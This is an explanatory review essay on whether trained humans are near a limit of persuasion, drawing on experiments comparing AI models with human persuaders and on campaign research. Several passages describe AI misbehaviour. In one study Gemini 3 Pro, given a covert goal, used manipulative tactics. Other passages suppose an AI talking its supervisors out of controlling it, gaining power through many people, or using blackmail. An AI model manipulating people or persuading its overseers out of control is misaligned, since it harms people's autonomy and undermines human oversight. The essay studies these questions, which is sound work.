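# Is human persuasion near a ceiling? AI compared with human persuaders

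## What the claim says and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion means intentionally changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied it in advertising, election campaigns and public health. More recently, they have also studied it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write an argument on request and then defend it in conversation. Researchers first compared them with ordinary people and later with elite debaters and professional fundraisers. These comparisons bear on how much better than a skilled human any persuader could be.

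In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that human responses are partly random and that trained persuaders already do about as well as that randomness permits. People often shorten this near-ceiling claim to "humans are already near the limit of persuasion", which omits that the persuaders are trained and that the people being persuaded have something to lose.

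Opinion divides roughly three ways. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that trained humans are near the limit, so AI has little room to surpass them. Others think AI could become far more persuasive than any human. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls this tier "genuinely superhuman persuasion" and places today's systems well below it. A third group thinks that reach and attention limit influence more than skill does. Simon (2026) takes this view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, as does Tappin (2025) in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*.

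### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Much of the AI literature treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. They define deception as manipulation that instils a false belief. A fundraiser who accurately explains what a vaccine costs is persuading rationally. One who makes a donor feel disproportionate guilt is manipulating, and one who invents a sick child is also deceiving.

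Other authors define persuasion differently. Some of the writers surveyed in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, use the word only for rational persuasion, as does Simon. Linch uses it more broadly, to include deception, the hijacking of attention and even the discovery of new religions. A persuader who may lie has more methods available than one who may not, so a ceiling on honest argument need not limit influence as a whole.

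Philosophers also disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most theories tie manipulation to bypassing reason, to trickery or to pressure, and each account has counterexamples. If manipulation is hidden influence that bypasses conscious reasoning, then a teenager who openly nags for a new phone is not manipulating anyone. Broadening the definition to all non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. Defining manipulation as trickery covers Iago's treatment of Othello but not peer pressure, which need not involve a false belief. Defining it as pressure covers nagging but leaves out misdirection. A definition that accepts either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common.

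Deception is harder to define than it looks. The traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, is intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This can be done with a true statement, as when an academic books a hotel room as "Dr.", hoping the staff will take him for a physician. The definition may also be too narrow, because a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and convinces someone that it is, arguably deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Language models are an even harder case, because it is unclear whether words like "belief" and "intent" apply to them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites some philosophers who treat deception as a kind of manipulation and others who treat manipulation as a kind of deception.

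In practice the categories mix. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence. Experiments seldom distinguish the two, because they record how much people were persuaded but not how. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy. The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to, and in 8.8% without that instruction. Yet the instruction made no significant difference to how often the model changed people's beliefs. The researchers named their outcome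 "persuasive efficacy" because it may include the effects of both honest argument and manipulation.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

The central experiment on the near-ceiling question, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), uses the standard design for measuring persuasion. The researchers asked persuadees (the people whose views they were measuring) to rate their agreement with a British policy stance on scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group, which chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations, all in text, lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same stance again. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or a machine.

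Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured ways, so a later difference between them is unlikely to come from who was in which group. The control group accounts for the fact that people asked the same question twice often give different answers, even when no one has argued with them in between.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that the average agreement of treated people rises from 40 to 52, while that of the control group rises from 40 to 42. The treated group moved 12 points, but 2 of those would probably have come anyway. The persuasive effect is what remains:

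(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points (pp).

Researchers usually fit a statistical model that adjusts for starting attitude and topic instead of subtracting by hand, but the logic is the same. The result is an average, so a ten-point effect could mean that everyone shifted by ten points, or that one person in five shifted by fifty and the rest did not change.

Researchers also express the uncertainty in a sample estimate as a confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. If the invented example has 400 people in each group and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/400 + 20²/400), or about 1.4. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 7.2 to 12.8 pp. With 100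 people in each group, it would run from 4.5 to 15.5. Small studies can therefore miss real differences between a human and an AI persuader. In the actual experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated AI's lead over elite debaters at 4.6 pp, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the lead.

Numbers from different studies should be compared with caution because control groups and units differ. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, a harder test than comparing it with an irrelevant chat. A percentage point can be a point on an attitude scale, one more person in a hundred signing a petition, or a penny out of a £1 bonus. Using a neutral conversation as the control does not remove every distortion, because only treated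 people have heard an argument they might feel obliged to agree with. Measuring again later helps with that. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 pp but was still detectable, which is hard to explain by politeness.

### Four meanings of "ceiling"

The word "ceiling" can refer to the top of the measuring scale. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, however good the persuader. This limit comes from the questionnaire and is little evidence of a limit on persuasion itself, but it may have affected the comparison of AI with humans. AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move.

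It can also mean the best that any human has done. Across the laypeople and debaters in the first two studies of that experiment, the highest estimate for an individual was 9.9 pp, for an elite debater whom the researchers had coached. AI averaged 13.9 pp. However, the human best depends on who has been tested, and the experiment did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

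Another kind of limit is the most persuasion possible within a fixed format and time. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) looked for such a limit in single written messages. They showed 25,982 American adults either no message or a message of about 150 to 250 words, written by a human or by one of 24 language models of very different sizes. Larger models were more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns. The researchers estimated that each doubling in size added only about 0.9 pp. The larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly. The researchers therefore inferred an "imminent ceiling" of around 12 pp on how persuasive models could become through further increases in size.

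They limited the claim to static messages from models that nobody had trained to persuade, and the 2025 journal version includes the single-message restriction in its title, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The limit also depends on the format. In a later British study that Simon describes, conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more effective than a static message, depending on the model.

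The final limit is the most persuasion possible by any means, using any medium, any length of acquaintance and any quantity of evidence. No experiment can measure this limit directly, since a better method may always remain untried. It still matters most to the near-ceiling claim, because if randomness in human behaviour holds persuaders back, it should hold back every persuader in every format.

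A claim can be true of one of these limits and false of another. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of their contest in which the AI had to write messages about as short as the debaters' own, and about as slowly. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Those debaters may therefore have been near the limit for short, slowly typed messages, but a tie doesn't prove it, because both sides may have been well below that limit. They were not near the limit for a 14-minute text conversation, because the unrestricted AI did 4.1 pp better in one. Since whatever is achieved in one format is a minimum for what is possible by any means, this result also counts against a general ceiling at the human level, at least for stated opinions about public policy.

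### Attitudes, cheap actions and costly ones

Measures of persuasion differ in how much is at stake for the person being persuaded. Moving a slider on a screen has no consequences, signing a petition takes a little time and an email address, and giving away a £1 bonus costs £1. Changing one's vote, handing over savings or refusing a medical treatment can have serious consequences. The evidence so far suggests that success at one level does not reliably predict success at the next.

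In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the welfare of pigs. The models raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The researchers found no evidence that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between attitude change and signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures.

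Those correlations rest on few data points, and the eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they won, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link. But a real gap is plausible, because getting a sympathiser to act differs from changing an opponent's mind. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The researchers also checked whether this pattern arose because supporters had no room left to move on the attitude scale, and concluded that it did not.

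Akbulut and colleagues measured changes of belief, commitments in principle (such as agreeing to sign a petition or see an adviser) and commitments of money separately. The results varied too much by subject and outcome for a single figure to describe how persuasive AI is. On public policy, AI shifted beliefs and commitments in principle more than the information cards did, but made no significant difference to donations. On investments, it shifted beliefs and commitments of money. On health supplements, beliefs shifted in some conditions, but neither kind of commitment did.

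The sums at stake were small throughout, usually part of a bonus of a few pounds or dollars. Hackenburg and colleagues call their own £1 donation test low-stakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar criticism of earlier tests, in which participants gave up nothing or forfeited a small bonus to charity. The stakes stay low because researchers cannot ethically talk volunteers into serious harm. Experiments are therefore least able to test whether people can be persuaded to make large sacrifices against their own interests, which is what the near-ceiling claim is about.

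## The case that humans are already close to the limit

### The prediction and its scope

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is about AI's effects on society as a whole, with only a few paragraphs on persuasion. Those paragraphs are part of an argument against superintelligence, the idea of an AI far more intelligent than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because people have always extended their abilities with tools, AI systems should be compared with people who also have tools, including AI, rather than with unaided people.

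They think games give a misleading picture of this contest. Chess programs easily beat human players because human thought is slow, and a player working with a program can hardly do better than follow its moves. Most practical tasks don't require rapid calculation or split-second reactions. Where one does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part while people keep control of the rest.

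Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many other tasks, chance sets the limit. They call the error that remains however able the forecaster is "irreducible error", and it exists because the outcome is partly random. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, so a supercomputer would do no better than a child. They believe that in many areas "human performance is essentially near that limit", and they propose forecasting and persuasion as two of them.

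Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is narrow. They say that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make "the same prediction" about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, so the comparison with teams and tools presumably applies there too. A fair test would compare AI with something like a team of fundraisers who have a donor database and software for testing messages, and the task would be to persuade people to do something with a real downside for them. The prediction could still be right if a chatbot beat a random member of the public, did slightly better than a lone professional, or changed someone's opinion of a policy that hardly affects them.

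Narayanan and Kapoor do not specify how big a lead would be "meaningful." They admit that the prediction needs some care to make precise, because they are unsure how much to allow for well-known but minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion. A chatbot can talk to the same person every evening for a year without getting bored. If it eventually outperformed human persuaders that way, readers could disagree about whether the prediction had failed or the chatbot had merely exploited a weakness the prediction set aside.

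Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about advanced AI rests partly on the claim that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. An AI that could talk anyone into anything could talk its supervisors out of controlling it. They therefore consider controlling AI much more tractable if AI is no more capable than people who use AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

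Narayanan and Kapoor call the self-interest condition critical and often underappreciated. They criticize *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study of how well language models could persuade people, for using tests with little at stake. Even when participants had something to lose, it was money such as a £20 bonus that they could forfeit to charity, and people often give to charity without an AI urging them to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in such tests does not necessarily show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. They credit the researchers with acknowledging this, but complain that others misread the results anyway.

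The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to evidence that supports the people making it. Most research on human persuaders concerns votes and opinions, which seldom require anyone to act against their own interests. This research can show how much trained persuaders usually achieve, but it can't directly test the prediction.

The prediction holds only if chance limits what any persuader can do and trained humans already achieve most of what is possible within that limit. The essay offers no evidence specific to persuasion for either claim. Whether unpredictability limits persuaders as it limits forecasters is a separate problem. Political scientists have, however, collected a great deal of data on what trained humans achieve, and the results are discouraging for professional persuaders.

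### What professional campaigns achieve

American presidential campaigns hire some of the best-paid persuaders in the world. In *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements these professionals made for the 2016 election, in 59 experiments on 34,000 people over 29 weeks between March and election day. Each week they randomly assigned people in a new nationally representative sample to watch one campaign advertisement, sometimes two, or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote.

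On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating 0.049 points in the intended direction on a 1-to-5 scale, which is little more than 1% of the scale's length. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.1, so the true effect could be zero or could be large enough to decide a close election.

Small average effects alone are weak evidence of a ceiling, because they could hide a few successes among many failures. Researchers in several fields have long suspected that persuasion works well when the right message reaches the right person at the right time. If so, an AI that could find the right combination would have plenty of room to improve on human campaigns. Coppock and colleagues looked for such combinations by using the same method every week, so that only the advertisement, the audience and the timing varied. They found little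 sign that any combination worked much better than the others. The advertisements had similar effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and on people inside and outside the battleground states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and it made little difference whether a candidate's campaign or an outside group had paid.

Sampling error could explain the differences between advertisements, although the tests came close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09 for ratings and 0.07 for votes). The effect on vote intention varied between experiments with an estimated standard deviation of 2 points. An advertisement one standard deviation better than average would therefore gain nearly 3 points. The study is stronger evidence against very large effects than against effects of this size, which would still be valuable to a campaign.

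It also suggests why people believe in winning formulas. If journals had published only the statistically significant results for candidate ratings, readers would have seen four experiments: a large success in October, a large backfire in May and two other backfires in October. Theorists could then have proposed explanations of what made each one special, even though all four may have been flukes.

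Experiments in real campaigns that measure votes instead of survey answers also find small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised political advertisements across voting precincts and compared the Democratic vote share. The advertisements received more than 1.1 million impressions, and the study estimated a small effect with reasonable precision.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a random selection of voters. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman then added nine experiments of their own with Working America, a political organisation that canvasses voters, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect was again zero, even though canvassers, unlike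 advertisements, can respond to what a voter says.

Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in only two rare circumstances. One was when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. The other was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect had worn off by election day. Coppock, Green and Porter quote Kalla and Broockman's statement that "any persuasion near election day fails reliably".

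Lynn Vavreck, one of the researchers behind the 2016 advertising study, put the general lesson more bluntly in The New Republic's *Do political ads even work*, saying, "There are no game-changers." According to the article, volume rather than artistry makes the difference in campaign advertising. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because if the most artful ad does hardly better than an ordinary one, an even more artful ad from a machine should not do much better. It gives at least as much support to the view that reach limits influence more than skill does.

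### Why people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an explanation for results like these in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that communication could only have evolved if it benefited listeners as well as speakers. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until they were better off not listening. Humans therefore evolved what Mercier calls open vigilance, a set of mental checks that let in useful information and keep out most of the rest. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well.

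Mercier also argues that people who are tired, distracted or under pressure become stubborn, not gullible as is commonly thought, because people who can't evaluate a message properly tend to fall back on their existing beliefs. He thinks demagogues and propagandists succeed mainly by telling audiences what they already want to hear. People who do accept a wild story often do little about it. Many Americans told pollsters they believed the "Pizzagate" rumour, which placed a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria, but hardly any behaved as though children were in danger there, although one man did turn up with a rifle.

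That last point matters for the self-interest condition. If people examine a belief more carefully the more it would hurt them to be wrong, persuaders should have the most trouble where they could do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrow prediction would then be more likely to hold than the broad slogan people make of it.

But vigilance is a different obstacle from chance. A perfectly vigilant audience might be perfectly predictable, accepting all good arguments and no bad ones. Mercier describes listeners as open as well as wary, so a persuader could still do better by having better evidence, explaining it more clearly or answering more of their objections. His account suggests a low limit on what bluster and trickery can achieve and a much higher one for relevant information. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on chance being the main obstacle, because skill might overcome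 reasonable doubt but can't overcome chance.

Another evolutionary argument concerns speakers instead of listeners. In *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor suggests that evolution heavily optimised the human mind for persuasion, because persuading others helped people reproduce far more than mathematics did. AI should therefore surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. The contributor is unsure of this because language models already argue quite well. Another weakness is that natural selection favours people who are somewhat more persuasive than their neighbours, with a human memory and one conversation at a time, so the winners need not be close to the best possible persuader. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on this argument. They think human abilities depend much more on training and tools than on biology.

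### From small effects to a limit

Even if the election research is right about what campaigns achieve, several features of elections make those results a poor guide to the limit of persuasion, which is the most that anyone could achieve.

The experiments measure the effect of one more message. By the autumn of a presidential election, most voters have been hearing about the candidates for months, and another advertisement may do little because earlier ones have already persuaded the voters who could be persuaded. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign's advertisements could together move a voter by at most 20 points, and that each one produces 5% of the movement still possible. The first advertisement moves the voter by one point. After 60 of them, only 20 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.9 points, remain, so the next one adds less than 0.05. A researcher who tested only the 61st advertisement would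 find almost no effect, although the first 60 had moved the voter by about 19 points.

Evidence from real campaigns only partly supports the saturation explanation. The New Republic reports that television advertisements have significantly larger, though still small, effects in lesser contests such as elections to the House of Representatives. Saturation would predict this, because voters usually know less about those candidates. One analysis of the 2016 experiments also found that effects on vote intention shrank as the campaign went on. But when Coppock and colleagues showed the same advertisement in different months, it worked about equally well each time, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the saturation explanation.

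Advertisements are also brief and can't respond to a viewer who thinks "but what about her record on trade?" Data on them therefore can't establish how far a persuader could get by answering that question and the next ten. Canvassers can answer, which makes Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect more impressive. But that estimate comes from general elections, where party loyalty gives most voters a strong reason to ignore a stranger on the doorstep, and it reflects only the methods canvassers used at the time.

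Better methods did help. According to a 2017 Scholars Strategy Network brief on Kalla and Broockman's research, Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade, then directed its later efforts towards them. Those voters remained persuadable up to election day. In one state, targeting based on the experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polling, past experience and intuition.

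That is a remarkable gain in a field where the average effect is zero. The organisation achieved it by using analysis instead of guesswork to choose whom to talk to, without needing more eloquent canvassers. Experienced professionals had been performing well below what was possible with the same staff and voters, and nobody could have known this from the earlier averages. Narayanan and Kapoor might fairly reply that this was a trained human team using a simple analytical tool, which is the kind of opponent they have in mind for AI. But if the relevant humans are teams that run careful experiments, studies of ordinary campaigns don't show how close those teams are to a limit.

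### Deep canvassing

The best-known exception to the pattern of small, short-lived effects comes from Broockman and Kalla themselves. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), they tested deep canvassing in a randomised trial in South Florida, with 56 canvassers and 501 voters. The conversations lasted about ten minutes, which is long for a doorstep chat.

Deep canvassers mainly exchange personal stories with residents rather than present arguments. *Martin Buber*, an article on the psychology of suffering, describes how a canvasser first asks a resident to rate their support for a law that would improve the rights of transgender people. The canvasser then asks the resident to tell a story about a time when other people did not accept them, and listens without judging. The canvasser responds with a short story about feeling something similar because of the political situation of transgender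 people.

Prejudice against transgender people fell by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people had fallen between 1998 and 2012, and the change lasted at least three months. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, even after the researchers showed voters opposing arguments. Before this trial, the same kind of reasoning that treats a long record of small effects as a limit could easily have led someone reviewing the evidence to conclude that no ten-minute conversation with a stranger would produce lasting change on a divisive subject.

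Defenders of the near-ceiling claim can reply that the canvassers were trained humans, so their success raises the human standard that AI would have to beat. That is true, and deep canvassing does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it does make the election research weaker evidence for that prediction. If trained persuaders could overlook a much more effective method until quite recently, they may be overlooking others now, and an AI might find one first.

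A defender could also say that the conversations changed how voters felt about a group of people, which required little sacrifice from them, and that changing opinions on contested issues is harder. Some evidence supports this. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, supporters of different parties talked for ten minutes with little moderation. They became more sympathetic to the other side, but their opinions on issues did not change significantly, and most of the effects soon faded. One effect that remained after two to three weeks was a greater willingness to talk across party lines. An American study, *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, also found large falls in hostility after brief conversations between untrained members of opposing parties, but its results suggest that discussing areas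 of disagreement may undo the benefit.

Unlike in deep canvassing, nobody in these conversations was assigned to change the other person's mind. They show that talking alone is not enough to move opinions, but not what a practised persuader could do in the same ten minutes. The reply that deep canvassing asks little of people is stronger. A voter who becomes kinder towards transgender people has given up very little, and no one has shown that listening and exchanging stories would get a person to hand over their savings. Deep canvassing shows that the size and durability of an effect depend heavily on method, but it provides no evidence either way about whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests.

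### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

In slides presenting the ideas of *AI as Normal Technology* at a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". Persuasion is not on the list, and it is not obvious where it would go. A persuader may fail because people are fickle, which is an intrinsic limit. But a persuader may also fail for lack of the right fact at the right moment, which is a limit of knowledge or speed that a machine could help with.

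Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the prediction in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to answer an objection from the writer Scott Alexander. He had argued that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded them for making the most accurate forecasts possible, so there was no reason to think human forecasting had reached its maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this missed their point because they had never tied human ability to biology. They quoted the original prediction, including the part about persuasion, and stood by it.

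According to the guide, irreducible error can change over time. Better polling improves election forecasts, and so does training forecasters to use the new data. But the guide argues that forecasting is unlike chess, where massive computation gives a decisive advantage. In its view, a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost as much out of the available information as is possible.

All of this is about forecasting. The guide doesn't explain what would correspond to polling data in persuasion, or why a trained team should already be extracting nearly all the influence that a conversation allows. And if, as the clarification implies, the limit moves when better data arrive, humans who are near it today may not be near it in five years, particularly if AI systems gather and use the new data faster than people do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advances in AI to improve human performance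 too. That may well be right, but it makes the prediction harder to test. The human team in the original essay had "simple automated tools", and at some point a team that relies on AI to choose its targets and draft its replies is no longer a human persuader in any useful sense.

Elsewhere, the guide notes that many widely predicted dangers, including the use of AI to manipulate elections, have not materialised. This is evidence about social outcomes, which could have several explanations besides a limit on persuasive ability. Campaigns may have been slow to adopt the technology, or voters may never have seen the messages.

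Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than human experts, and they traced its advantage largely to how quickly it could supply information. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument, because they say speed is what lets machines pull ahead. Persuasion by text may therefore have more in common with chess than they supposed. The finding doesn't contradict their prediction as worded, which is about getting people to act against their own self-interest. They don't count changing an opinion or prompting a gift to charity as that.

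That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and summarised their current worldview in four theses. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. The theses neither repeat nor withdraw the persuasion prediction. The distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks does not settle the matter either, because persuading someone to donate is an open-ended task with an easily verified result.

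## The case that AI can go far beyond human persuaders

### Altman's forecast and the balance of power

In October 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". His prediction was nearly the opposite of the one Narayanan and Kapoor later published. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes his post beside one from October 2026 by Elon Musk, who expects "super persuasive super intelligences" to overwhelm many people, possibly including himself.

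Altman's post gave an order of events but no argument for it. He came closer to one in a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said someone had once warned him never to believe that propaganda doesn't work on him, because "they just haven't found the right thing for you yet". If that is right, everyone is persuadable and the hard part is finding what works on each person, a kind of search that computers do well. Altman was most scared that this could happen by accident, with the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and subtly convinces people of something nobody intended. Cowen was less worried because, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

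In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) are more concerned with who would gain. They expect persuasive power to shift towards whoever has AI specialists, money and personal data, and towards whoever faces the fewest legal restrictions. If companies sold persuasion as a service, people might need only money to sway a large audience. If governments banned businesses from using it, the advantage could pass to states and criminals. They also point out that a companion chatbot could work a paid recommendation into each user's conversation, whereas a celebrity can't record a separate advertisement for every fan. The chatbot could also ask what the user thought of last night's political debate, then cast doubt on one of the candidates.

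None of this requires a chatbot to be better than a good canvasser in any single conversation. That makes the argument hard to dismiss but also compatible with the near-ceiling claim, since a million conversations of ordinary quality can have a large effect. Burtell and Woodside's evidence that tailoring makes persuasion stronger is thin. They cite a survey in which 76% of customers were frustrated by impersonal recommendations, which is more relevant to shopping than to changing minds.

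Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shares the concern about power. After AI out-persuaded human experts in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, he wrote in *Import AI 462* that whoever controls such systems can change society. He also quoted the researchers' more hopeful suggestion that cheap persuasion could help small charities and public defenders compete with richer opponents.

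### Combining the talents of many people

One argument that AI could be far more persuasive than humans is based on exceptional human persuaders. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders have an extraordinary effect on certain listeners and little effect on others. Perhaps most people are susceptible to at least one such persuader, even though none of them can persuade most people. If so, an AI that combined all their abilities could persuade most people using only methods that humans have already used.

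The gain from combining persuaders' skills depends on how much their audiences overlap. Imagine ten persuaders, each able to get 20% of people to make some demanding commitment. If their successes are independent of each other, about 89% of people (1 − 0.8¹⁰) could be persuaded by at least one of the ten. But if all ten succeed with the same suggestible 20%, combining them adds nothing. A system that has mastered all ten styles would also persuade only 20% if it had one attempt with each person and picked a style at random. The argument therefore depends on people differing in what persuades them, and on the system being able to tell which style will work on each person.

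The evidence that people differ in what persuades them is mixed. The 2016 campaign advertisements worked about equally well on very different groups of voters, although an advertisement can't be tailored as finely as a conversation. *levels of superpersuasion*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, accepts that a personalised version of history's most persuasive leaders may be possible, but doubts that people vary enough for tailoring to more than about 100 types to add much.

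The same author suspects that much apparent charisma comes from circumstance. Rasputin gained his influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. Steve Jobs was famous for bending people to his view of reality, but this had little effect beyond selling computers and phones. If circumstances explain most of such influence, there may be less skill to copy than the legends suggest.

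*Slightly super persuasion will do* replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could wait too. It could also back many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who made progress. This is a reasonable account of how an AI might gain power, but it is weaker evidence about persuasion, because looking for receptive people and favourable moments works even if most people can't be persuaded most of the time.

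### Knowledge and better offers

An AI also knows more than any human persuader. *Levels of superpersuasion* guesses that most people spend no more than about 1% of their time learning to persuade, while a language model gets something like expert training in everything. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that this advantage could make superhuman persuasion possible without trickery.

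Binder thinks the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. The persuader's skill lies in finding actions that benefit both sides. Two people may have little to offer each other, but someone who knows what hundreds of people want can arrange trades among them and keep part of the gains, much as a market maker profits from trades between buyers and sellers of stock.

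Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. The Democratic leader had almost no formal authority when Johnson took the post, and the two previous leaders had both lost their seats. Johnson noticed that seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had places they didn't much want. He treated all 203 committee seats as available to trade. Senators got better assignments and knew they owed them to Johnson, which gave them a reason not to cross him. Many disliked and distrusted him, but that made little difference. Binder argues that an AI could do the same with far more people and a far larger set of possible deals, so it would probably far surpass human persuaders through honest persuasion alone.

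If Binder is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still hold, because people who accept a good offer are not acting against their own interests. But Binder is still concerned, because each person might gain from a deal with an AI while wishing that the AI had not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit and barely slow the AI down, because everyone else would still accept. Rival AIs might make better offers and keep each other's share small, but Binder thinks a small lead could also compound until one of them dominates.

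Johnson could offer people something in return, which an AI may not be able to do. *levels of superpersuasion* points out that even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, and that intelligence alone doesn't provide money, status or company. Binder answers that a sufficiently knowledgeable AI could often solve people's problems itself. This seems plausible for tax returns and medical questions, but less so for loneliness or ambition.

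Another LessWrong post, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, concludes from an informal experiment that bribery and blackmail work best, and that an AI able to discover everyone's secrets and desires would eventually be vastly superhuman. Such an AI might well get its way, but a threat to reveal a secret is closer to coercion than to persuasion, so this kind of success would be little evidence about the limits of argument.

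### Human plateaus and the human-plus-AI team

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, questions how anyone could know that humans are near the limit. By the post's account, human efforts to predict the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, reached about 90%. Speed limits humans at chess, but it doesn't explain AlphaFold's gain or the new proofs AI has found for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years. In both cases, people had reached the limit of human ability, and the task allowed for better results.

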